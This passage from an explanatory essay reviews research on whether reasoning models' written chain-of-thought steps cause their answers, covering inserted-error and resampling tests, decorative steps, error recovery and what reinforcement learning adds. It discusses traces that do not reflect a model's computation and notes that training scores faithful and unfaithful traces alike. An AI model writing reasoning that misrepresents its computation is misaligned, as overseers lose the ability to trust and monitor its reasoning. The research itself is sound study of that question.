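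An experiment on a current model could test whether mistakes on longer puzzles come from the length of the text or from a wrong rule. *LEAD* (2026) already uses a suitable format for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt gives the best strategy, and the model writes down every move and the resulting position, which shows whether it chose the wrong move or chose correctly and then wrote down the wrong position. The study also has a version in which the model sees only the current position and makes a single move. Researchers would use this version to retest the model several times on each position where it failed in a long trace. If the mistakes disappear, they came from the length of the text, and the model has a rule that works. If the model keeps making the same wrong move, its rule is wrong for that position. A puzzle with invented rules would make it unlikely that the model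 remembers the solution. With GPT-5.5 or a later model, the test would have to use sizes at which the model still fails, and it would also show whether Bubeck is right that the old collapse is gone.

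## Whether the written steps cause the answer

If the written steps carry out a procedure, each step depends on the state written before it, so changing that state should change everything that follows. In the puzzle with five objects, swapping two letters in the second row should lead to a different last row. If the answer stays the same, the model either reached it another way or corrected the change. Researchers can run this test on any open-weight model, and much of their disagreement is about what an unchanged answer means.

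### Four ways to interfere with a trace

For 111 + 435, a model might write "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". Researchers can interfere with this trace in four ways:

- They can cut it short after 511 and make the model answer at once. If it says 546, it can finish without the remaining steps, but it may still use them when it does write them.
- They can insert an error, such as changing the second 511 to 611. If the model then writes 641, it read the number from the text. If it writes 541, it got the result from somewhere else.
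- They can resample a step by letting the model continue many times from just before it and from just after it. The difference in how often it reaches the right answer shows how much the step changed its chances.
- They can leave the text alone and patch the activations at one written number, which can show in which layers the model uses it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model relied on its written reasoning by making it answer early or inserting errors into the reasoning, then checking whether the final answer changed. They found that the written reasoning does not always reflect the model's computation. Later researchers have applied similar methods to individual reasoning steps.

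### Steps with almost no effect

Quanta Magazine reported that between 30% and 60% of the steps in some leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. The figure comes from a team at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, give each step a score by slightly changing the numbers in it and asking the model for its final answer immediately. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

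TTS(s) = ½ · ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

Here y* is the answer the model gives after its full trace, s is the step, C is all the steps before it, and a prime marks a version with changed numbers. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability of y* from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when their numbers are changed too. The score is then (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16. The second term raises the score of a step that repeats an earlier result, such as a check, even if the model doesn't need it.

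The team counted a step as decorative if its score was 0.005 or lower. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. Effective and decorative steps alternated within the same trace.

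The score can understate the importance of early steps in long calculations, because the model has to answer right after the step being scored. If a problem requires squaring a number a hundred times, the model cannot give the final answer after the third squaring, whether that squaring is right or wrong. The probability of a correct answer is close to zero in both cases, so the step scores near zero even though every later value depends on it. This may be why later steps scored higher on average, and some of the steps counted as decorative may have been necessary.

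Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest of its trace. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. But a model may need a step to write the later steps, even if it no longer needs that step to answer once the trace is written. In the puzzle with five objects, a model can answer from the last row alone, although it needed each row to write the next.

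Training a model on shortened traces is a better test, because the model then has to write short traces itself. After training on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used an average of 488 tokens on MATH instead of 732 and still got 88% right. Zhao and colleagues call this a 66% reduction, but 488 is two-thirds of 732, so the reduction is one third. A model can still be running a procedure when that much of its trace is padding, as long as the padding doesn't include the steps that carry the state.

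### Where the chance of success changes

Resampling gives a picture of the whole trace. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from there:

pot(c) = P(y = y* | question, c)

Here c is the trace so far, y is the answer the model goes on to give, and y* is now the correct answer. The Apple team estimated the potential by having a model continue the trace 128 times from each point. The table shows how often four patterns appeared in traces that ended in the right answer, on 2024 AIME problems that the model sometimes got wrong.

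| Model | Trained to reason | Sharp rise | Sharp drop | Rise only at the very end | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Some of the sharp rises make sense to a human reader. In one problem about the dimensions of a box, Qwen2.5-7B's chances rose when it wrote that two sides had to be equal, and again when it solved a cubic equation. Other rises do not, as in a problem where a Qwen2.5 model's chances rose only slightly as it set up two equations and found the first unknown, then rose sharply when it used that value to find the second unknown and added the two.

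The steps in a flat stretch may still be necessary. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a long multiplication the model has to do may leave the potential unchanged because the model always gets it right. If a model carried out a procedure without mistakes, the potential would be 100% throughout. With occasional slips, the potential would climb gradually as fewer steps remained. For the model that solves the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi half the time, it would start at 50% and reach 71% halfway through. Sharp rises therefore probably mark places where the model had to choose an approach, and competition problems have many such places. We can learn little from these rises about how the model carries out the approach it has chosen.

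The rises also have a statistical cause. Suppose the potential is 50%, and the next sentence is equally likely to raise it to 80% or lower it to 20%. Over all traces, the average stays at 50%. But 80% of the traces that end in the right answer went through the better sentence, so the average among correct traces is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. Bachmann and colleagues prove that this average never falls along correct traces. It would rise even if the model were only guessing, since a lucky guess also ends with the right answer. In one long trace by Qwen3-0.6B, the potential did not rise until the model gave the answer 80, which was correct but did not follow from anything it had written.

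The same team also gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginning of traces written by Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-20B. As little as 20% of a trace clearly improved its accuracy on the 2025 AIME. Only text passed between the models, so the smaller model must have used what the text contained. This contradicts the third view in its general form, at least for hard problems. It does not show that the smaller model followed the steps, because the first fifth of a long trace may already contain most of a solution.

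*Thought Anchors* (2025), by Paul Bogdan and colleagues, also uses continuations from partial traces, here to find the sentences that most help a model reach the right answer. Its second method uses "receiver heads", attention heads that focus on particular earlier sentences. A sentence scores highly if these heads attend to it strongly from sentences several steps later. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies this score to traces from a 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1. Many of the high-scoring sentences set out a plan or questioned earlier work without adding a calculation or fact.

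This fits the idea that choosing what to do matters more than doing it. But a method that counts attention from several steps later will miss a number that only the next step uses, such as a carry digit, and most states in an explicit procedure are used only by the next step. High attention also doesn't prove that a sentence affected the answer.

### Errors that models recover from

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran the largest of these experiments on inserted errors in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They edited the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. At five points between 10% and 90% of the way through a trace, they made one of seven changes, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there eight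 times. A model passed if at least five of the eight answers were right.

Researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning to see whether the models would recover. One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is put in front of it. The equation is 500 + N = 9N − 12, so N is 64. The researchers inserted the false statement that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the question. Most models recovered almost every time, whether the insertion was a wrong step, a false fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The two strongest models stayed above 99% on repeated wrong steps, with up to five in one trace.

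Models used extra text to recover from the edits. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. Expressions of doubt, which normally appear in about 15% of sentences, became much more common just after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding the single word "Wait" after the edit also helped on the logic problems, raising the pass rate by an average of 20.5 percentage points when the edit was the start of an unrelated trace inserted 10% of the way through.

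Paraphrasing the trace so far without changing its content lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The paraphrase removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, often with much shorter traces. If only the content mattered, paraphrasing should have made no difference. The wording seems to affect how often a model checks its work, and so whether it catches its mistakes.

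This study used only problems that every model, even the smallest, had already solved. The question and the earlier steps also stayed in place, so a model could often work out the correct step again. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models and found a clearer effect of size. A wrong calculation reduced accuracy by 50–60% in small models and by much less in large ones. Superfluous steps reduced it by no more than 6%, even in the smallest models.

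Small models therefore often continue from the number in the text. Large models may do better because they check the text more carefully, or because they can solve these problems without it. Accuracy scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Ignoring a step or correcting it

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, examined what a model writes after an error. They gave GPT-OSS-20B 256 three-digit additions, with the steps in the same format each time. When they changed a digit in a number that the next step needed, that step's result changed to match in 39.3% of cases on average. Even when the model just had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number only about half the time.

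Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half the model already had its answer independently of the trace. That is possible, but the trace still contained "541 + 5", so the model could have recomputed the correct sum in one pass. It would then still be using its trace, though not the number the team had changed.

The team then let the model continue writing after the error. They sorted 60 of these traces by hand, and a language model sorted all 3,072.

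| What the model did after the error | By hand | By a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Calculated with the error but gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The last two rows are the clearest cases of a trace that did not produce the answer. After the false step 252 + 500, for example, the model subtracted 325 to reach the correct sum, 427, and it could only have chosen 325 if it already had the answer. Together the two rows make up a little over a fifth of the traces by either count.

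The first row is harder to interpret. A model that writes "112 + 100 = 812? Wait" may have redone the addition, or it may already have had the final sum and detected that 812 would not lead to it. A test that measures only whether the final answer changed, as Lanham and colleagues' did, cannot distinguish these two cases from each other or from cases in which the model calculated with the error and then discarded the result.

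Three-digit addition is also unfavourable ground for the first view, because a model can often do it in a single pass.

### Attention heads that read the latest state

Examining circuits inside the network can show more directly whether a model reads its own steps. In 2024, Vivien Cabannes and colleagues coined the term "iteration heads" for the attention heads that carry the latest written step into the next one. Pan and colleagues report that in a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

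This is close to the finite-state machine in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, except that they set the weights by hand, whereas iteration heads develop in training. But a chain of heuristics also has to read the latest state. A model that had learned the right next row for only some combinations of row and swap would still need a head that finds the current row. Iteration heads are therefore evidence against the third view, but they are consistent with both the first and the second. To tell those two apart, researchers would have to check which row the model writes after each combination of row and swap.

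Whether a model uses a written step seems to depend partly on a signal inside the network that a reader of the trace cannot see. In steering experiments, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average activations at low-scoring steps from those at high-scoring ones to get a direction in the network's activations. They then took cases in which a 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1 had answered correctly despite an altered step. Adding the direction at that step made the answer wrong in 55% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random direction. Across their tests, adding the direction also increased attention to the step by an average of 193%.

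Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched activations from prompts with worked examples into prompts that contained only the question. This made the correct answer to school mathematics problems more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. They took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the result shows how worked examples affect a model but is only indirect evidence about the steps it writes.

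### When the edit changes the mechanism

All experiments with inserted errors assume that the model works the same way after the edit as before. Kang and colleagues tested this on the second addition in their traces, such as 511 + 30. When they altered the first number, for example from 511 to 611, the model continued from the altered number only 21.1% of the time. When they also forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on other sums without errors, the rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns recorded on sums that did contain errors, it was 14.7%, so the rise was not caused simply by forcing the model to use recorded patterns.

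Their explanation is that the model normally uses the written number, but relies on other information when the number seems wrong. Patching at different layers supports this. When they swapped in the altered number between layers 5 and 19, the model tended to use it. When they swapped it in earlier, the model mostly kept its original result, perhaps because later layers could still detect the mismatch. By the last layers, the model had probably already settled on a result.

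If this is right, low figures such as 39.3% underestimate how much a model normally depends on its steps. But the 73.3% may be too high, because forced attention doesn't occur in normal use either. Kang and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues, who found that an intervention can activate a pathway that normally plays no part. The 73.3% also comes from one model doing one easy kind of sum.

*Thought Editing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model may ignore or backtrack from an inserted sentence that it would never have written. The post therefore also tests edits made only by choosing among sentences the model produced itself.

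### Testing with the model's own slips

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using the model's own mistakes. If a model gives the right letter in a row of the five-object puzzle a probability of 97% and a wrong letter 2%, random sampling could produce either one. Researchers can continue the trace many times from each letter and compare the results. The activations before that letter are identical in both cases.

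The puzzle should have a random starting row and enough swaps that the model fails if it answers without writing out the steps. After a wrong letter in one row, the later rows could follow from the error, the model could point out the mistake and repair it, or the rows could become correct again without comment. If the later rows usually follow from the error, the model is using the written row as its state, but if they often become correct without comment, it is keeping the state somewhere else.

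Researchers could test whether a correction is real or comes from a hidden answer by blocking attention to the earlier rows and leaving the question visible. A model that corrects a row by redoing the last swap would then lose access to the row it needs. Any model that still made the correction would have to be tracking the objects in some other way.

The same puzzle can help distinguish an explicit procedure from a chain of heuristics. There are 120 possible orders and ten ways to swap two places, which makes 1,200 cases. Researchers could write each order into a trace, follow it with each swap, and check the row the model writes next, both early and late in long traces. If the only errors are random, the steps follow an explicit procedure, but repeated errors on the same cases would point to heuristics.

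## What reinforcement learning adds

Reasoning models learn to write out steps in two stages, first from text and then by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. If the second stage teaches new rules, a reasoning model may run procedures that its base model lacked. If it only makes the base model's better reasoning traces more frequent, the rules still come from the text, with any gaps they have.

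### Training on checkable answers

As in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, the model first writes several traces for one question, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. A program then scores each final answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and for a programming task it runs test cases. Finally, the software changes the parameters to favour the traces that scored above the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula that sets how strongly each trace counts:

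Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the score of trace i, r̄ is the average score of the group, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each right trace gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The parameters then move in the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

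where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives to trace yᵢ for question x, and ∇ marks the change in the parameters that would raise it most. The logarithm of a trace's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so every token in a trace gets the same weight.

The score doesn't depend on the steps, so in the cafeteria problem a model could write 23 − 20 = 4 and then 4 + 6 = 9 and get full credit, because the two mistakes cancel out. Mistakes rarely cancel out, so over many questions training still favours correct steps, but only to the extent that they lead to right answers. Training also reinforces any useless sentence that appears in a successful trace.

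If every attempt at a question fails, the average reward is zero, so every attempt's weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has about a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. Training on answers alone therefore has to start from something the model already does occasionally. Some researchers think this training only selects among abilities the base model already has, and others think it installs new procedures.

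### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the case for selection by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time, the chance is

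1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model still solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images, using open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During training, one model's accuracy on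 the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. The team therefore read the traces for the hardest school-level problems that each version had solved. At least one trace was correct for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so luck does not explain the result.

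They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's traces under the base model. It was about as low as that of the base model's most typical traces, and they conclude that the training added no new reasoning paths. This evidence is weaker because it comes from 16 traces for each of two problems, and because perplexity is an average that can hide a decisive step. A single token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token trace by only about 1.4%.

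Pass@k can also hide gains in reliability, which matter most for a procedure. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 100-step calculation without a mistake in only 0.6% of attempts, but it has a 78% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of completing it on the first attempt. Both would count as able to do the calculation at k = 256, though only the second can do it reliably.

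### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for selection inside the network. They grouped the sentences in a reasoning model's traces by their activations into 5 to 15 kinds per model, such as sentences that check a result or set a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a direction in the base model's activations that makes it write such sentences.

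The researchers then combined the two models so that the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes it too. When the two would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of sentence should come next, and the software adds the matching direction to the base model's activations. The table gives accuracy for two pairs in which reinforcement learning alone produced the reasoning model.

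| Model size | Problems | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | School-level (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 88% |
| 7 billion | Competition (MATH) | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 32 billion | School-level (GSM8K) | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| 32 billion | Competition (MATH) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Across four such pairs and three sets of problems, steering only 5–12% of the tokens closed about 76% of the gap. Choosing the kind of sentence at random closed only 20–28%, and steering in random directions made the base model worse than no steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

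The figure was only 11% for four models that had learned by imitating R1's traces, a method called distillation. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a distilled model beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. So distillation seems to add abilities that the base model lacks, and experiments on small models distilled from R1 may provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

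The conclusion fits school-level problems better than competition problems, where steering left 40–50% of the gap in the two larger pairs. The combined system also runs the whole reasoning model at every token to decide when to steer. Knowing when to backtrack can require recognizing that the current approach will fail, and that recognition may be most of the skill.

### Combining known operations

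The main evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new procedures comes from tasks that researchers invented so that the base model could not have seen them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, for example, g(f(abc)) is cbaa. The model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of functions then taught it to work out combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions when it had trained only on shorter ones. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had no such effect.

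Yuan and colleagues report on their project page that a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on separate functions became excellent at each one but could not combine them until training included simple combinations. They also object that base models catch up with RL-trained models at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, only on tasks the base models already do fairly well.

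*OMEGA* (2025) reports the same failure in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately could rarely solve problems that needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), by contrast, training on problems made of two linked parts raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.27% to 69.39%. The second part cannot be solved without the answer to the first, so scoring the final answer also indirectly checks one intermediate result.

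In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found both selection and improvement in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The task was arithmetic with invented symbols for the numbers 0 to 10, where totals wrap around to 0 at 11. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 10, then 9, then 3. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by undoing the operations from the end. The team taught the model a forward and a backward method on problems of two to five steps, without showing it which method suited which problem. They then ran reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps.

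Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the longer problems from 47.0% to 95.7%. The model learned which method suits which problem in about 40 training steps, then slowly got better at carrying the methods out. A model that knew only the backward method went from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suit it but stayed at about 12% on the rest. No new method appeared in any run. The team tested these models on the lengths used in reinforcement learning, so the gain does not show that the rule works at every length.

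Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models also learned to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if the earlier training had included chains of two. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that a model that never solves a long chain gets no signal from it, whereas Yuan and colleagues started with easier combinations.

Success on unseen combinations can also be uneven. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, the models could handle more numbers and new arrangements of the operations, but they remained unreliable on some arrangements in which one long chain of operations has to come first, even when the number of levels was the same. An explicit procedure for the game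 would work regardless of the arrangement.

### A sudden jump on an unsolved puzzle

The strongest evidence for a new procedure comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They took Manufactoria, an old browser game about building factories that sort robots by coloured tape, and turned it into a programming language that no model had seen. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept only tapes that contain a certain series of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

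Training with pass-or-fail scores alone achieved nothing, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to pass-or-fail scores. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model wrote fully correct programs less than 1% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

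Yet a model could fail 12,800 times in a row and still have a small chance of success on each attempt. At the team's default setting of 768 attempts per training step, 450 steps give about 345,000 attempts. If the model wrote a correct program once in 100,000 attempts, it would do so about three times, and training could then amplify those successes quickly. One would expect this to produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump. For traces that rare, selection and installation are hard to tell apart, because selecting a trace the model almost never produces is in practice the same as learning it.

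The learned skills did not extend to new kinds of problem. In a second task, writing programs that simulate a bouncing ball, trained models could solve harder versions of problems they had practised and combine practised skills, but they mostly failed when the solution needed a different idea.

Cai and colleagues tried to push models past this limit in 2026. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, had the model learn from a stronger model's traces on those problems, and then ran reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, so the gain probably depended on the stronger model's traces.

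Comparing single steps would separate the two claims better than comparing final answers. Researchers could give the base model and the trained model the same correct, half-finished trace on Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic problems, then record which operation each model does next and whether it gets the result right. If the base model calculates as accurately but more often chooses the wrong operation, training has changed only the choice. If the trained model gets operations right that the base model almost always gets wrong, training has installed or repaired a rule. Testing both models on problems several times longer than any in training would show whether the rule still holds.

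### Checking, backtracking and setting subgoals

Reinforcement learning makes checking, backtracking and setting subgoals more frequent in reasoning traces. A model checks when it tests a result, for example by substituting N = 64 into 500 + N = 9N − 12 and finding that both sides equal 564. It backtracks when it drops an approach and returns to an earlier point, and it sets a subgoal when it names an intermediate result to aim for. Venhoff and colleagues found that base models can be steered into all three behaviors, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite earlier work that found "aha moments" in base models before any reinforcement learning.

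A habit may become more frequent simply because it earns reward on the training problems. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model on problems of which 90% suited the forward method, it used that method about 90% of the time. The model had learned which problems the method suits. An increase in backtracking after training could have the same explanation.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that the habits that training increases most are not the ones that best predict a right answer. Recovering from mistakes still helps reasoning models. On tasks that need step-by-step computation, they recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as models without such training. Even so, they recovered only 23.0% of the time on a set of visual puzzles. On a logic benchmark that relies more on recognising patterns, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored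 higher.

The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* describes research that compares these habits to a discussion among people with different temperaments and expertise. Researchers from Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute compared traces on more than 8,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions and switched perspective much more often than DeepSeek-V3. On a chemistry problem, R1 interrupted itself with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while V3 reached a wrong answer without interrupting itself.

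Researchers tested whether the conversational style causes the accuracy. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, they found a feature that activates on expressions of surprise or realisation. Amplifying it raised accuracy on an arithmetic task from 27.1% to 54.8% and made the model check its intermediate results more often. In separate experiments, base models rewarded only for accuracy became more conversational without any training on dialogue. After 40 training steps, a 3-billion-parameter model that had first learned from dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for one that had first learned from monologues.

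The steering experiment is good evidence that the habits matter, because a signal for surprise contains no information about any particular answer. The experiment does not show that the model contains several reasoners, nor do the researchers claim this. A single expression of doubt that triggers a check would have the same effect, much as the word "Wait" helped models recover from edits to their traces. The result also comes from a distilled model, so it may not apply to R1.

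### A controller for unreliable steps

These habits could together act as a controller, a learned part of the model that decides whether to go on, check or go back. Such a controller can make a calculation dependable even if it improves no single step. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. It checks every step, accepts right ones with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and redoes any step it rejects. An accepted step is then right with probability

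pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If p is 90%, a is 95% and b is 10%, this comes to 98.8%, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake from about 0.003% to 31%. If each step has to pass a second, independent check, the chance rises to 88%, and the model still writes each step about 1.2 times on average. In the million-move Tower of Hanoi run, ordinary software did the checking by counting votes. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check steps in its trace, because traces with useful checks end in right answers more often.

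Real checks are unlikely to be this good, since the same network writes and checks each step. Like voting, they remove random errors much better than errors caused by a wrong rule.

The controller seems to be heuristic. Venhoff and colleagues describe what reinforcement learning teaches as heuristics for when to use each ability. In their 32-billion-parameter pair, steering at random positions still closed 28% of the gap, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on good timing. Models also check less when someone paraphrases the doubt out of their trace, even though the mathematics is the same. A fixed procedure would check at set points regardless of the wording.

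A heuristic controller does less harm when an exact test exists. In Countdown, a model can find candidates by any method, because simple arithmetic shows whether 3 × 7 + 5 reaches the target of 26. As long as the model always runs that test correctly and keeps trying, a bad choice only wastes tokens. In the puzzle with five objects, the only way to test the last row is to redo the swaps, so if the controller skips that check, an error can go unnoticed and make the answer wrong. Reinforcement learning should therefore produce dependable results on problems like Countdown sooner than on problems like the swap puzzle.

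### Izmailov's doubt

Even if the controller works well, its text might not describe what the model is doing. Pavel Izmailov of New York University, who also works for Anthropic and was on its original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning might give models an incentive to write faithful traces, but "I would say the chances are not very high."

The scoring formula supports him, because it gives a faithful trace and an unfaithful one the same score if they reach the same answer. In the maze experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy while the share of correct paths with a valid search record fell by almost half. On problems that a model cannot solve without writing down intermediate state, training rewards traces that contain that state, but the score does not depend on whether people can read them.

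Researchers could test this by saving copies of a model at intervals during reinforcement learning on the five-object puzzle. For each copy, they would measure how often a wrong letter in one row carries through to later rows, and how often a person reading the rows can tell which swap the model just applied. If the first rate rises during training while the second falls, the model is relying more on its trace as people become less able to follow it.

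## Explaining a reasoning model at two levels

If a model computes with its written steps and people can follow them, researchers can explain the model without tracing every activation. Teachers explain a pupil's long addition similarly, without describing the pupil's brain. They describe the rule for columns and carries, and add that the pupil knows the digit sums but sometimes forgets a carry. In a two-level explanation of a reasoning model, the upper level is the procedure that a reader finds in the trace. The lower level is the step function, which is whatever the network computes to produce one written step from the text so far. Researchers describe this function by what it does and how often it fails, without saying how the neurons compute it.

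### The account in symbols

Let x be the question and s₁ to sₖ the steps written so far. The next step is a random draw that depends only on this text:

sₖ₊₁ ~ F(x, s₁, …, sₖ)

The step function F covers all the forward passes needed to write one step. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in the same way, token by token. It compares the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset.

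This formula is true of any ordinary language model, even one whose trace is nonsense, so it explains nothing yet. A two-level explanation adds a rule R for reading the trace and a procedure G:

zₖ = R(s₁, …, sₖ)

zₖ₊₁ = G(x, zₖ), with probability 1 − ε

Here zₖ is the state that a reader finds in the text, such as the current column and carry, and ε is the rate of slips. The rule for reading this state has to be simple, and researchers have to choose it in advance. Otherwise the rule could do the calculation itself and find the right state in any text.

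The account is true of a model if four conditions hold:

- The written state carries everything the next step needs.
- The step function treats the same state in the same way wherever it occurs, early or late in a trace and whatever the surrounding words.
- Each step is small, so that a short description covers what the step function does.
- A mistake in a step shows in the text.

### A long addition

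Suppose a model adds 478 and 356 like this: "8 + 6 = 14, write 4, carry 1. 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, write 8. The answer is 834."

After the first sentence, the state consists of the next column, the carry and the digit 4. To write the next sentence, the model needs only that state, two digits from the question and one of the 200 digit facts. The same facts apply to the third column and the fortieth. If the model writes 7 + 5 + 1 = 12, a reader can find the mistake by checking that sentence alone.

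The account also predicts the effect of editing the trace. If someone changes the first carry to 0, the second column becomes 7 + 5 = 12, so the model should write 2, carry 1, and end with 824. With numbers this short, the model might still answer 834, so a real test needs longer numbers.

### A sentence that skips steps

One competition problem is to find how many ordered pairs of positive whole numbers x and y satisfy 1/x + 1/y = 1/12. A model might write, "This is (x − 12)(y − 12) = 144, and 144 has 15 divisors, so there are 15 pairs."

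The answer is right, but the sentence leaves out most of the steps. Multiplying by 12xy gives 12y + 12x = xy, which rearranges to xy − 12x − 12y = 0. The key step, which is missing from the trace, is adding 144 to both sides so that the equation factors as (x − 12)(y − 12) = 144. Both x and y must be greater than 12, so both factors are positive. Since 144 = 2⁴ × 3², it has 5 × 3 = 15 positive divisors, and each gives one pair.

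The model may have done these operations in successive layers, or it may have recognised a familiar type of equation and recalled its factored form. It would write the same sentence either way. A two-level explanation then has to describe the step function as something that turns equations of this type into their factored form, which leaves most of what we wanted to explain hidden inside that function.

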